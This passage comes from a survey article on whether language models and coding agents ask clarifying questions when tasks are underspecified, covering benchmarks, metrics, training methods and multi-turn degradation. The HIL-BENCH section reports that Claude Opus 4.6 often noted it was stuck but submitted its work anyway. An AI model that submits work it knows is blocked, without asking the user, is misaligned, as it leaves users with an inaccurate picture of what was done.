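Optimal round adherence, or ORA, measures whether the model asks about the right number of questions:

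ORA = exp(−(n − m)² / 2σ²), with m = K + 1 and σ ≈ 0.425m.

The extra round in m is for writing the code, but the published definition counts only questions in n. The score falls to 0.5 when n is off by half of m. If the definition is taken literally, a model that asks the one necessary question about a task with one gap has n = 1 and m = 2 and scores 0.5, while an unnecessary second question would raise its score to 1.0. The plain number of questions is easier to interpret.

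### What the models did on ClarifyCodeBench

The team tested six models in seven configurations, running Claude Sonnet 4.5 both with and without extended reasoning. A model that asked about every gap and nothing else would ask an average of 1.65 questions per task.

| Model | Questions per task | TKQR | ORA | Pass@1, complete tasks | Pass@1, tasks with gaps and a chance to ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
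| GPT-4o | 1.26 | 0.22 | 0.33 | 35.0% | 27.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.29 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 48.8% | 38.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.22 | 0.29 | 0.23 | 43.8% | 29.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1.54 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 50.0% | 39.1% |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.46 | 0.07 | 0.13 | 47.5% | 27.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, reasoning | 0.24 | 0.12 | 0.20 | 50.0% | 34.3% |
| GPT-5, reasoning | 0.70 | 0.21 | 0.26 | 52.5% | 41.1% |

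No configuration had a TKQR above 0.30, even with a metric that is lenient about stopping early. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen3 rarely asked anything. Gemini 2.5 Flash asked more than enough questions, but many of them were not about the gaps in the task. On tasks with one gap, the best model, DeepSeek-V3.2, asked the key question 30% of the time. On tasks with two gaps, no model asked both key questions more than 8% of the time, and on tasks with three, almost no model found all the gaps.

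Models also seem to notice some types of gap more often than others. Three of the models asked about every missing detail of numerical precision, such as the number of decimal places, but no model found more than 12.5% of the missing comparison rules, such as how to break a tie. These categories are small, so the exact rates mean little, but the pattern is plausible. A missing number of decimal places leaves the output format visibly incomplete, while a program can break ties without anyone having thought about how it should.

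Extended reasoning didn't make Claude Sonnet 4.5 ask more or better questions. It asked slightly fewer, and its TKQR stayed at 0.12. This is the only direct comparison, because the team ran GPT-5 only with reasoning. The result makes sense, though, because a model can use the extra reasoning to choose a plausible interpretation of the task and continue without asking.

Fang and colleagues compared four kinds of input: the complete task, the task with gaps, the task with gaps and a chance to ask, and the task with gaps followed by all the annotated questions and answers. On tasks with gaps, models had higher pass@1 when they could ask than when they couldn't. The annotated questions and answers helped more clearly, bringing scores to slightly below those on complete tasks. Models can evidently use most of the answers they get, so their main weakness in this experiment was in finding the gaps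 and asking about them.

### How far to trust these numbers

The size of the losses between complete tasks and tasks with gaps, 7.8 to 19.8 points, is uncertain because the two sets of scores probably come from different problems. Fang, Li and colleagues (2026) mention in a follow-up study, *CONTRA*, that ClarifyCodeBench has 80 fully specified tasks alongside the 419 with gaps. The scores on complete tasks fit a set of 80, since they are all multiples of 1.25%, apart from rounding. With so few tasks, a score near 50% has a margin of error of about 11 points in either direction. The losses all go in the same direction, but their size could partly reflect easier problems in the smaller set.

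The token limits may also have affected the results. Models without extended reasoning could produce only 1,024 tokens, which leaves little room for a difficult contest program and an explanation. Those with reasoning had 8,192 and could use them up before finishing. This might explain why Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved fewer of the tasks with gaps when it reasoned at length (34.3% against 38.2%). A model that runs out of tokens also can't ask a question.

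The simulated user is more literal than a person. If the model asks a sensible question about something the annotators didn't list, the simulated user replies that there is no ambiguity, which may make the model less likely to ask again. A real user might answer the question or mention another detail unprompted. The benchmark also leaves out users who give a wrong answer or don't know what they want.

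When text is deleted from a contest problem, the missing information is known, but sometimes the task is still clear without it. One published failure involves a stack of 100 cards, each labelled 0, and the deleted sentence guarantees that the stack never runs empty. The model's program starts with an empty stack, which contradicts the remaining text. In another, the annotators removed an example, but the task still asks for a shortest palindrome, and the model produced one that was too long. In both cases the model misread the remaining text, so it didn't need to ask a question.

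### Results for newer models

The *CONTRA* study, from October 2026, tested newer models on ClarifyCodeBench, all at low reasoning effort and with at most five questions per task. It reports precision, here the share of questions that match a gap not yet covered, and recall, the share of gaps the questions cover. The table gives precision, then recall, for a plain prompt, a rerun of ClarifyGPT and the new method, CONTRA.

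| Model | Plain prompt | ClarifyGPT | CONTRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 20.6% / 14.3% | 13.6% / 37.4% | 36.2% / 34.6% |
| Grok 4.5 | 41.8% / 16.0% | 16.2% / 29.6% | 36.6% / 36.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44.7% / 31.8% | 16.6% / 17.7% | 58.7% / 44.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 59.3% / 15.1% | 20.0% / 28.5% | 50.2% / 36.7% |

With a plain prompt, the newer models still didn't ask about most of the gaps. GPT-5.5 asked good questions when it asked any, but it missed about 85% of the gaps. More capable models have come out since, so these rates may be out of date.

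In the rerun, at least 80% of ClarifyGPT's questions were off target, and it still missed most of the gaps. Disagreement between programs is a weak sign that a task is unclear, because a bug can also cause it and, as Richter and Papadakis found, programs can agree because they share a misreading.

CONTRA instead starts by having the model list as many questions as it can, with two plausible answers to each. The model then discards questions that are unrelated to the program's behaviour or that the text already answers. For each remaining question, it writes three programs that assume one answer and three that assume the other, and runs all six on the same inputs, of which there are at least seven. CONTRA keeps the question only if, on some input, at least two programs in each group give the same output and that output differs between the groups. This makes a bug in one program less likely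 to trigger a question. After each reply from the user, the model decides which of the remaining questions still needs an answer.

With GPT-5-mini, leaving out the check that removes questions the text already answers lowered precision from 36.2% to 26.5%, so models apparently tend to ask for information they already have. Leaving out the comparison of programs lowered precision to 28.0% but raised recall from 34.6% to 38.9%, so that check also removes some questions worth asking.

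Finding more gaps hardly improved the programs. With GPT-5.5, CONTRA more than doubled recall compared with a plain prompt, but pass@1 rose only from 62.5% to 64.6%. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, pass@1 rose from 56.1% to 57.3%. Differences this small could be due to chance. Perhaps these models already guess many of the deleted details correctly, from contest conventions or from memory, or fail mostly because the problems are hard. Either way, the number of gaps a model asks about poorly predicts how many more programs will work, at least on contest problems.

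Fang and colleagues also tested two coding agents, Claude Code and OpenHands, both running on the smaller Qwen3.8-27B. Claude Code found 6.3% of the gaps and asked questions on 5% of the fully specified tasks, while OpenHands found 8.4% and asked questions on 32.5%. With the same model, CONTRA found 20.7% of the gaps and asked questions on only 5% of the fully specified tasks, so a better procedure for choosing questions can find more gaps without asking more often when the task is clear.

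### Why models guess, and what training them to ask achieves

Wu, Khaku and colleagues (2025), in *ClarifyCoder*, argue that models guess because of the way they learn to follow instructions. In instruction tuning, developers train a model on pairs of a task p and a correct program a, and adjust it to reduce

L = −Σ log P(aₜ | a₁, …, aₜ₋₁, p).

The training loss falls when the model gives a higher probability to each token of the finished program. If every answer in the training data is a program, training never rewards the model for opening with a question, and the data contains no tasks that call for one. The usual benchmarks also discourage questions. Okanagan scored low on the original HumanEval tasks because the scoring rule treats a question as a failed attempt.

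To change this, the team had Google's Gemini rewrite 10,000 programming problems to make them ambiguous, incomplete or contradictory, and write suitable questions for each. They then used almost 30,000 pairs of unclear problems and questions to train DeepSeek Coder, a model with about 7 billion parameters, to respond to such problems by asking questions.

After training, the model asked questions in 57% of its responses on a revised version of HumanEvalComm, up from 24%. The share reached 64% when the training loss covered only the questions and not the task text. A language model judged that 48% and 52% of responses, respectively, contained useful questions, up from 21%. Adding examples to the prompt or telling the model to reason step by step had much less effect. The increase after training supports the claim that training data affects how often a model asks questions.

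After receiving answers to their questions, however, the two trained versions wrote worse programs than the original model, with pass@1 of 35% and 29% compared with 42%. On ordinary HumanEval tasks, all three scored between 73% and 75%, so the training had not damaged the model's general ability to write code. The trained versions seem to have trouble using the answers. Their training pairs end with the questions, so they never practised turning a reply into a program. Wu and colleagues conclude that their method improves questioning without sacrificing code generation, but that holds only for tasks that were clear from the start.

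Models trained on example questions can also learn the form of a question better than its purpose. *Asking What Matters* (2026) describes training Qwen3 8B on 3,000 pairs of incomplete software issues and suitable questions. The trained model often asked about details already in the issue, or asked generic questions that did not address the specific problem. The team then used reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own questions and gets a higher reward for better ones. According to the *CONTRA* study, the rewards depend on whether the question is relevant to the task and whether the user can answer it.

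## Clarification in long tasks and over many turns

A coding agent can find some missing details in the project, such as which file breaks an export. But the files may not show whether the user wants a report by calendar quarter or fiscal quarter.

A wrong guess also does more damage in a long task. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, describe an agent that spends 30 actions on a table with the wrong kind of quarter. In a code base, the same guess could by then be in a database query, a chart and the agent's own tests, so the tests wouldn't reveal it.

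### How much asking helps with vague software issues

Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Ambig-SWE*, made all 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified vague. GPT-4o summarised each issue, keeping the technical terms but dropping most of the detail, especially code snippets and error messages. Agents then worked under three conditions:

- Full: the agent receives the original issue and can't ask questions.
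- Hidden: the agent receives the summary and can't ask questions.
- Interaction: the agent receives the summary and has to question a simulated user, played by GPT-4o, which has the original issue and knows which files need changes.

All six models solved more issues with Interaction than with Hidden, up to 74% more, but fewer than with Full. Claude Sonnet 4's success rate with Interaction was 89% of its rate with Full. The figure was up to 80% for Claude Sonnet 3.5 and Haiku 3.5, 59% for DeepSeek-V2 and 54% for Llama 3.1 70B.

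With questions, Sonnet 3.5 solved 39.6% of the issues and Haiku 3.5 solved 26.8%. Sonnet 4's rate is unclear because the text gives 41.8%, but a breakdown by type of question implies about 62%.

The relative figures can overstate how much questions help, because agents solve some vague issues without asking. Suppose an agent solves 50% of issues with the full text, 30% with only the summary, and 40% with the summary and the chance to ask questions. Asking questions brings it to 80% of its full-text performance, but closes only half the gap between the summary and the full text.

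The summaries were also vaguer than most real issues. The team found that naturally underspecified issues from SWE-bench had more code snippets, error messages and file references.

In a second experiment, the agents could choose whether to ask for clarification. Each received either a full issue or a summary, with one of three prompts. The table shows how often they made the right choice, which was to ask about summaries and not about full issues. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

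| Model | "You can ask" | "Check that nothing is missing" | "Asking is critical" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 74% | 74% | 89% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 60% | 84% | 76% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 54% | 57% | 63% |
| DeepSeek-V2 | 69% | 57% | 51% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48% | 47% | 52% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Qwen 3 Coder never asked a clarifying question. With the strongest prompt, Llama asked questions on about 93% of the full issues, while Sonnet 4 did so on only 3%. Sonnet 4 also failed to ask on 18% of the summaries. The strongest prompt helped Sonnet 4 but made DeepSeek worse, so no single instruction solves the problem for every model.

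The experiment counted only questions from the first three turns, which could penalise an agent that reads the code before asking. Reading first seems to work better, though. The two Claude Sonnet models explored the code and then asked roughly four questions per issue. Qwen 3 Coder, when forced to ask, began asking immediately and asked six, but obtained only slightly more information than Sonnet 4. DeepSeek often asked about implementation details that an ordinary user wouldn't know.

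### Gaps that appear only during the work

An agent can't ask about a gap it hasn't reached yet. *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) has 300 tasks built around this problem, half of them changes to code bases and half database queries. Annotators put three to five "blockers" in each task, which are missing values, ambiguous phrases or contradictions. For example, one task is to count "quick pit stops", but nothing defines "quick".

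On the database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 asked about 61% of the blockers when it could explore the database, but 11% when it had only the task description. A round of questions before the work starts would therefore miss most of the blockers, even if the model asked about every one it could see at that point.

The agent asks through a tool that returns the missing information if the question targets a blocker and "irrelevant question" otherwise. Trinh and colleagues score the questions with

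Ask-F1 = 2PR / (P + R),

where P is the share of questions that target a blocker and R is the share of blockers the agent resolves by asking. An agent that asks 50 questions to resolve four of five blockers has an R of 80% but a P of only 8%, so its Ask-F1 is 14.5%.

The next table shows the share of tasks that each model solved in at least one of three attempts.

| Model | Database, all information | Database, may ask | Blockers resolved | Code, all information | Code, may ask | Blockers resolved |
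|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% | 67.3% | 2.0% | 23.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 67.3% | 1.3% | 27.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 84.7% | 5.3% | 36.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 69.1% | 9.4% | 34.6% |

The benchmark's design explains part of this drop. The team kept only tasks that reference models solved at most 5% of the time without asking, and an agent has to resolve every blocker to pass. If it has a 61% chance of resolving each of four blockers, it resolves all four only 14% of the time (0.61⁴). In everyday work, some guesses are right, so these scores are a better measure of how well models ask than of how often they would fail in practice.

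Models sometimes noticed that something was missing but didn't ask about it. In 45% of the Opus 4.6 failures that the researchers classified as poor alignment with the task, the model wrote that it was stuck but submitted its work anyway. The GPT models more often acted on a wrong belief without noticing that anything was missing.

### Whether requirements, planning or coding goes wrong first

In *SWE-RPG*, Zhou, Chong and colleagues (2026) tried to find where agents go wrong. Their benchmark has 163 tasks from 31 Python and Java projects and keeps the original issue texts. For each task, they used the developers' discussion, patch and tests to reconstruct a plan and a list of requirements that the issue leaves implicit.

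One task was to fix a bug in OpenRefine, a program for cleaning up data. The program removed spaces at the edges of values in tab-separated files even when the user had turned trimming off. The fix also had to leave the import of comma-separated files unchanged, though this requirement was implicit. An agent that changed the import of both formats would have misunderstood the scope of the repair, even if its code was good.

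Three agents, each combined with six models including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6-Terra, solved an average of 31.5% of the tasks. GPT-5.6-Sol classified each failed run by the earliest stage that departed from the references. That stage was requirements or planning in 46.7% of all runs, or about two thirds of the failures. Depending on the agent and model, it was requirements in 24.5% to 46.0% of all runs, planning in 5.5% to 17.8%, and coding in 7.4% to 37.4%.

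These figures support the view that working out what to build is a major difficulty, but they don't measure how well agents ask clarifying questions, because there was no user to ask. Classifying each failed run by its earliest failure also raises the share attributed to requirements, since a run with both a missed requirement and a coding error counts only as a requirements failure. Because the references came from a finished patch, some of the "requirements" may be choices that nobody could have inferred from the issue.

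The share of requirements failures also varies with the agent software. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Codex and Claude Code solved nearly the same share of tasks (40.5% and 39.3%), but 26.4% of Codex's runs were requirements failures, compared with 40.5% of Claude Code's.

### Training agents to ask questions worth their cost

Trinh and colleagues also used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3 32B to ask better questions. A question that targeted a blocker earned 0.3 points, and an irrelevant or repeated one cost 0.1. If a question has a probability p of hitting a blocker, its expected reward is

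0.3p − 0.1(1 − p) = 0.4p − 0.1,

which is positive when p is above 25%. A further reward at the end for the share of blockers found makes it worthwhile to ask at slightly lower odds. Developers who want fewer interruptions could raise the penalty. At 0.3 points, for example, a question would need a 50% chance of success.

After training on 120 tasks of one type, the model asked better questions and solved more of 30 new tasks of that type. It also improved on the other type, which suggests it had learned more than a few rules about databases or code. However, the test sets were small, and the new tasks contained the same kind of planted gaps.

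*Asking What Matters* (Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig, 2026) took more account of what users can answer. Its first attempt at training produced generic and redundant questions. The researchers then rewarded four properties equally: a question should ask for something the issue doesn't already contain, be specific to that issue, be answerable by the user, and ask for information that helps agents solve issues. Among kinds of information, error messages had the highest weight. A user can copy an error message into the chat but probably can't explain the order in which a program's components run.

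The trained model, CLARITI, has 8 billion parameters. For each of 250 vague issues, it asked questions before a separate coding agent started work, and GPT-5 answered the questions using the full issue.

| Source of the questions | Issues solved | Questions per issue |
|---|---|---|
| No questions | 22.4% | – |
| Model trained only on example questions | 24.2% | 1.5 |
| GPT-5 | 35.6% | 5.1 |
| CLARITI | 36.8% | 3.0 |
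| CLARITI without the answerability reward | 24.4% | 2.5 |
| CLARITI without the relevance reward | 32.0% | 2.2 |
| Full issue, no questions | 41.6% | – |

CLARITI closed three quarters of the gap between results on the vague and full issues. It led GPT-5 by only three issues, so its main advantage is doing about as well with 41% fewer questions.

Without the answerability reward, almost all of the benefit disappeared. The researchers think unanswerable questions clutter the coding agent's context. This probably isn't the full explanation, because measured answerability fell only from 0.373 to 0.341, and the agent still solved 29.6% of the issues with the help of GPT-5 Nano's questions, which scored 0.339. Chance differences between training runs may also have contributed.

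### When an answer still helps

Gulati and colleagues measured the effect of timing by withholding a detail and supplying it at 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the number of actions the model normally needed with full instructions. The agents couldn't ask for the detail.

The researchers expected the value of an answer to fall as more of the work came to depend on the missing detail. They express this as

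V(t) ≤ V(0) × (1 − C(t)),

where V(t) is the value of the answer at time t and C(t) is the share of the actions so far that depend on the detail. The formula assumes that the agent can't undo its work. That may be true of a sent email, but an agent can rewrite a function.

The results differ accordingly. The table gives the share of cases in which at least one of three attempts succeeded. The tool-use tasks come from MCP-Atlas, where agents call external services, and the coding tasks from SWE-Bench Pro.

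| Missing information | Never supplied | After 10% | After 50% | After 90% | From the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal, tool use | 40% | 78% | 44% | 39% | 80% |
| Goal, coding | 46% | 86% | 67% | 71% | 83% |
| Constraint, coding | 56% | 81% | 74% | 68% | 81% |
| Input, coding | 63% | 100% | 79% | 75% | 83% |

A late explanation of the goal was useless on the tool-use tasks, but on the coding tasks even very late answers were better than none. According to the paper's abstract, any clarification after the midpoint does worse than never asking, but the coding results contradict this. The coding part used only 18 task variants and three models, so small differences such as 67% against 71% mean little. Waiting also raised the average number of unnecessary actions on the coding tasks from 0.7 to 10.4.

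In a separate test with 300 sessions of simulated office work, the models could decide when to ask for clarification. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of its sessions, on average 43% of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, about halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked.

Coding agents often have time to read the project and ask questions before they change anything. *Termination Lag* (2026) reports that agents first edit the source code at a median step of 9 to 45. An agent that asks a question just before that edit can draw on what it has read, and it has no code to undo yet.

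### Requirements that arrive after coding has begun

Even an agent that asks at the right time can't collect requirements the user hasn't thought of yet. *Harvesting SWE Benchmarks from Wild Vibe Coding Sessions* (2026) examined 34 tasks that developers had spread over several sessions. The more requirements developers first raised in later sessions, the more of the final code the agent first wrote in those sessions (a rank correlation of 0.69).

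Agents can usually carry out a late request, but they don't always keep the rest of the program working. In *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements* (2026), agents satisfied 717 of 927 later requests at the first attempt. In 76 of those 717 cases, the program failed another requirement the user had already given.

In *Requirements After the First Edit*, Jiang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) estimated how much of a coding agent's earlier work is lost when requirements arrive late. According to *The 2× Rework Tax* (2026), an account of their study, they analysed 3,553 sessions from *SWE-chat*, a collection of open-source developers' real work with coding agents. They looked for requirements that arrived after the agent had begun editing and counted how many of its earlier lines disappeared in the next five edits. An average of 57.5 lines disappeared, compared with 29.4 after other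 edits in the same sessions, when the agent had written a similar amount of code.

That is a ratio of 1.96, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.31 to 2.82. Matching the edits more strictly lowered it to 1.66, with an interval of 0.97 to 2.71, which barely includes 1, or no difference. The line counts are also rough, because reformatting or renaming a file can look like a deletion. Some code was also deleted because the user changed a requirement, not because the code was wrong.

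The finding that late requirements hardly affect correctness comes from a separate experiment with 25 tasks, in which agents received a constraint either at the start or in a second round. Agents that received it late replaced 9.3 lines in the second round, compared with 0.1 for agents that had it from the start. Final correctness was 92.9% with the late constraint and 95.0% with the early one. GPT-5.6-Sol, one of the two models, changed slightly fewer lines over both rounds when the constraint came late. On small tasks, then, a late requirement seems to postpone work more than add to it. The experiment can't show whether correctness held up in the much longer real sessions.

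A warning that a constraint would follow made no measurable difference. The agent needs the constraint itself.

Accounts of the study disagree about whether users could have stated their requirements earlier. The researchers classified 82.1% of the late requirements as preferences and 16.0% as reactions to the program. *The 2× Rework Tax* concludes that users could have stated most of the late requirements at the start. Pipeline Mag's *Requirements After the First Edit Cost Coding Agents Double* (2026) argues that people often discover what they want only when they see the code. The categories don't settle the disagreement, because a preference can also form while the user is looking at the program. A question at the start can bring out a preference the user already has, but if the preference hasn't formed yet, a quick first version may be more useful than a longer specification.

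### Why a conversation can make the code worse

Adding details one message at a time can lower accuracy even if the model receives all of them in the end. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, split 600 complete instructions into small pieces. A simulated user gave the general request first, then added at most one piece per turn. Split this way, the duplicates task might begin with a request to remove duplicates from a list, and only a later message would say that no copy of a repeated number should remain.

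The team also gave models all the pieces in a single message, to check whether splitting itself had lost information. The table shows average scores on Python tasks for five of the 15 models, with the mean of all 15 in the last row.

| Model | Original instruction | All pieces in one message | One piece per turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 88.4% | 82.9% | 61.3% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 78.0% | 76.2% | 65.6% |
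| o3 | 86.4% | 87.2% | 53.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 96.6% | 88.7% | 72.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97.4% | 95.7% | 68.1% |
| Mean of 15 models | 72.1% | 65.6% | 50.6% |

On the Python tasks, the mean score fell by about 30% when the pieces arrived over several turns. Across all six types of task, including mathematics and database queries, the average loss was 39%. When all the pieces arrived in one message, the models kept 95.1% of their original performance across the six types, so the loss came mostly from spreading the pieces over several turns.

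Laban and colleagues found that models often write a complete solution too early, filling the gaps with assumptions. When new details arrive, the models build on that solution even if it is wrong. Their best runs were only moderately worse in conversation, but the difference between good and bad runs more than doubled, so the same conversation could succeed once and fail the next time.

Repeating earlier information helped only partly. Across four types of task, GPT-4o scored 59.1% when the user gave one piece of information per turn, 65.3% when the user also repeated all earlier pieces at every turn, and 76.6% when the user instead repeated everything once at the end. It scored 90.9% when it got all the pieces in one message in a new conversation. The model had received the same requirements by the end of the last two conditions, so the 14-point difference most likely comes from the earlier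 answers still in the conversation.

The simulated user only supplied details, whereas a real user might also point out mistakes. The models also date from 2025 or earlier. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026), which tested question answering with document search, still found losses over several turns, but at least one model kept nearly all of its accuracy. *Found in Conversation* (2026) trained five models using the answers they gave when they had the full instructions, and this removed most of the loss. The loss therefore seems to depend on how developers train a model, and it may be much smaller in some current models.

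### Restarting from one specification

Laban and colleagues recommend asking the model to consolidate everything the user has said, then starting a new conversation with the result. Their experiment supports restarting with a complete list of requirements, but they wrote that list themselves. A model's summary may omit a detail or present one of its own assumptions as the user's wish, so the user should check the summary against what they want before using it.

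With a coding agent, a new conversation may not be enough, because the old assumptions can also be in the files. For a fair test, the user would start from the project as it was before the failed attempt and give the agent only the corrected specification. A few runs are better than one, since results vary even with the same text.

If most of these runs succeed, the old conversation or the code it produced was probably the problem. If they fail in different ways, the specification may still leave something unspecified, or the task may be too hard for the model. If they all make the same mistake, the model may be misreading a clear sentence or filling a gap with the same guess each time, so another restart is unlikely to help.

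## Checking an interpretation with examples, tests and formal conditions

Lahiri gives "Find the shared elements from two lists" as another example of an unclear request. A model might restate it as "return the elements that occur in both lists", and most users would probably approve. But neither wording specifies what the program should return if both lists contain the same number twice. A prose restatement can have the same gap as the request, and a user who missed it in the request will easily miss it again.

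### Choosing an input that separates the readings

A concrete example avoids this problem if the readings give different outputs for its input. The shared-elements request has at least two readings.

| Input lists | List each shared value once | Keep repeats |
|---|---|---|
| [1, 2, 3] and [2, 3, 4] | [2, 3] | [2, 3] |
| [1, 2, 2] and [2, 2, 3] | [2] | [2, 2] |

The first pair of lists doesn't distinguish the two readings, because the user would approve [2, 3] under either. With the second pair, the user chooses [2] or [2, 2], and that choice shows which reading to implement, even if the user hadn't noticed the ambiguity beforehand.

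If the two readings are equally likely, the uncertainty is one bit, and a correct answer about the second pair removes all of it. A yes-or-no answer can't remove more than one bit on average, however well the model chooses the example. Telling apart eight equally likely readings therefore takes at least three such questions on average. An example that splits the readings unevenly removes less. With four equally likely readings, an example that fits two of them removes one bit, but one that fits only one removes about 0.81 bits on average. Asking the user to supply the output can remove more than one bit, because there may be more than two possible answers.

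These figures hold only if the user answers correctly. If a random 10% of the user's answers are wrong, a question with an even split removes only about 0.53 bits of uncertainty.

### How TiCoder selects its questions

TiCoder automates the search for such examples. *Interactive Code Generation via Test-Driven User-Intent Formalization* (2022) introduced the idea and tested it with simulated answers. Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation*, developed it further and also tested it with people. The system works in five steps:

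1. A language model writes a set of candidate programs and a set of tests from the request. In the benchmark experiments, it wrote 100 programs and 50 tests per task.
2. TiCoder runs every test on every program.
3. It ranks the tests by how evenly they divide the programs.
4. It shows the user the top test and asks whether the expected output is right. The user can answer yes, no or "undefined", which means that the program need not handle this input. In one variant, a user who answers no also supplies the correct output.
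5. It discards the programs that conflict with the answer and returns to step 3 until it reaches a set number of questions or runs out of tests.

The user ends up with the approved tests and a ranked list of the remaining programs. If P programs pass a test and F programs fail it, the test's score is

s = min(P, F) / max(P, F).

An even split scores 1, and a test on which all programs agree scores 0. Programs that crash count towards neither P nor F.

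In one of the paper's examples, from MBPP, the task is to check whether a text "contains sequences of lowercase letters joined with an underscore". The task's author meant exactly two sequences. The model writes three programs, A, B and C. A wrongly allows a capital letter at the start, B wrongly allows more than two sequences, and C is correct.

| The test expects the program to accept | Programs that pass | Score |
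|---|---|---|
| A text that starts with a capital letter | A | 1/2 |
| `aa_bb_cc` | A and B | 1/2 |
| `aa_bb` | A, B and C | 0 |

If TiCoder first shows the user the `aa_bb_cc` test and the user answers no, only C remains. If it shows the capital-letter test first, the answer removes only A, and the user has to answer a second question. Before the user answers either question, A ranks highest because it passes all three tests, two of which are wrong. Agreement between a model's own tests and programs is therefore a poor substitute for the user's answer.

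ClarifyGPT looks for the same kind of disagreement but asks the user about it in prose. TiCoder's questions are more precise, but its ranking can put an unhelpful test first. For a task about counting zeros in a list, the top-ranked test used an empty list. Eight programs passed it, 11 failed and 61 crashed, which gave it a score of 0.73. The reference solution also crashes on an empty list, so the simulated user answered "undefined", and TiCoder could not discard any programs.

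TiCoder also can't separate readings that none of its programs follow. Richter and Papadakis found that the programs a model writes for an unclear task often all behave alike. Every test then scores 0, so the ranking doesn't help in choosing what to ask.

### What TiCoder's two evaluations found

In the user study, 15 people each completed three short Python tasks, using a different assistant for each. Every task came with five programs, one of which was correct. The programs were written by GPT-3.5 or taken from the benchmark. Participants had to find the correct program or decide that there was none. The first assistant showed all five programs. With the other two, participants first answered questions about two tests, and the assistant discarded the programs that conflicted with their answers.

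| Assistant | Correct | Mental workload, 0–100 | Time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programs only | 40% | 45.5 | 328 seconds |
| User approves or rejects tests | 84% | 28.0 | 284 seconds |
| User supplies the expected output | 64% | 29.5 | 254 seconds |

The rise from 40% to 84% was statistically significant, but the rise to 64% was not. Participants' self-rated workload fell significantly with both versions of TiCoder. The differences in time could be due to chance.

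The sample was small, and the tasks seem to have been split slightly unevenly between the assistants. The design called for 15 tasks per assistant, but the averages fit 6 correct answers out of 15, 11 out of 13 and 11 out of 17. Lahiri calls the participants professional developers, but the original paper lists nine of the 15 as academics.

The study also gave participants a clear description of each task and let them ask questions about it. The underscore task, for instance, now specified two sequences joined by a single underscore. The results therefore show that tests help people recognise the right program when they already know what they want, but not how well tests help people who haven't yet decided.

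Some participants answered the tests wrongly even when the description was clear. One task was to find the smallest missing number in a sorted list, starting from 0. For [1, 2, 4, 6] the answer is 0, and everyone who saw 0 as the suggested output approved it. But half of those who had to supply the output themselves wrote 3. Fakhoury and colleagues warn that people might also have approved a wrong suggestion of 3. After a wrong answer, TiCoder discards every correct program.

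The benchmark evaluation avoided such mistakes by using the reference solution to simulate the user. The paper's abstract reports a mean gain of 45.97 percentage points in pass@1 within five questions, and the main text gives 45.73. Neither figure matches the paper's results. Across seven models and two benchmarks, the mean gain is 33.5 points when the simulated user supplies correct outputs, and 26.3 points when it only answers yes, no or "undefined". For the three strongest models, GPT-3.5-turbo and two versions of GPT-4, the mean gains are about 20 and 17 points. The abstract mentions only four models, so its figure may come from an earlier version of the experiment.

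Most of the benefit came from the first question. On MBPP, GPT-4-32k started at 67.1% and reached 81.6% after one yes-or-no answer and 83.7% after five. At least one of its 100 programs was correct for 87.4% of the tasks, and TiCoder can't exceed this because it only chooses among those programs. The gains are also an upper bound for real use because they assume a user who always answers correctly. All the models are now several generations old.

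### Conditions that apply to every input

An approved example specifies the correct output for one input. A postcondition is a condition that the output must meet for every valid input, and a precondition defines which inputs are valid. Both are usually short, but it is easy to write a postcondition that allows many incorrect outputs.

Take a function that sorts a list of numbers. An obvious postcondition is that the output is ordered, meaning that no element is larger than the one after it. An empty list meets this condition, since it has no elements that could be out of order. So a program that always returns an empty list satisfies the postcondition. For the input [3, 1, 3], three possible conditions give these results:

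| Output | Ordered | Ordered and of the same length | Ordered, with every value as often as in the input |
|---|---|---|---|
| [ ] | Accepted | Rejected | Rejected |
| [0, 0, 0] | Accepted | Accepted | Rejected |
| [1, 3, 3] | Accepted | Accepted | Accepted |

Only the last condition rules out every wrong output.

Experts can miss such gaps too. Lahiri describes a postcondition that GPT-4 wrote for the shared-elements task in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker. It required every element of the result to occur in both lists, with no repeats. Expert reviewers had labelled it "strong", but even an empty list satisfies it. An automatic check that altered the correct outputs found the problem. The fix was to require a value to be in the result if and only if it occurs in both lists.

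Postconditions can also distinguish between readings of a task. In *Can Large Language Models Transform Natural Language Intent into Formal Method Postconditions?*, Endres, Fakhoury and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 write two in Python for the duplicates task. The first requires the output to contain as many different numbers as the input. The second requires every number in the output to occur exactly once in the input. For the input [1, 2, 3, 2, 4], the first condition accepts [1, 2, 3, 4] and rejects [1, 3, 4], and the second does the opposite. A user who can read Python could pick the one that matches their intent. Neither is complete, because the first also accepts the original list unchanged and the second also accepts an empty list. Lahiri adds to the second a requirement that every number occurring once in the input appear in the output. This rules out the empty list but still allows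 [1, 1, 3, 4].

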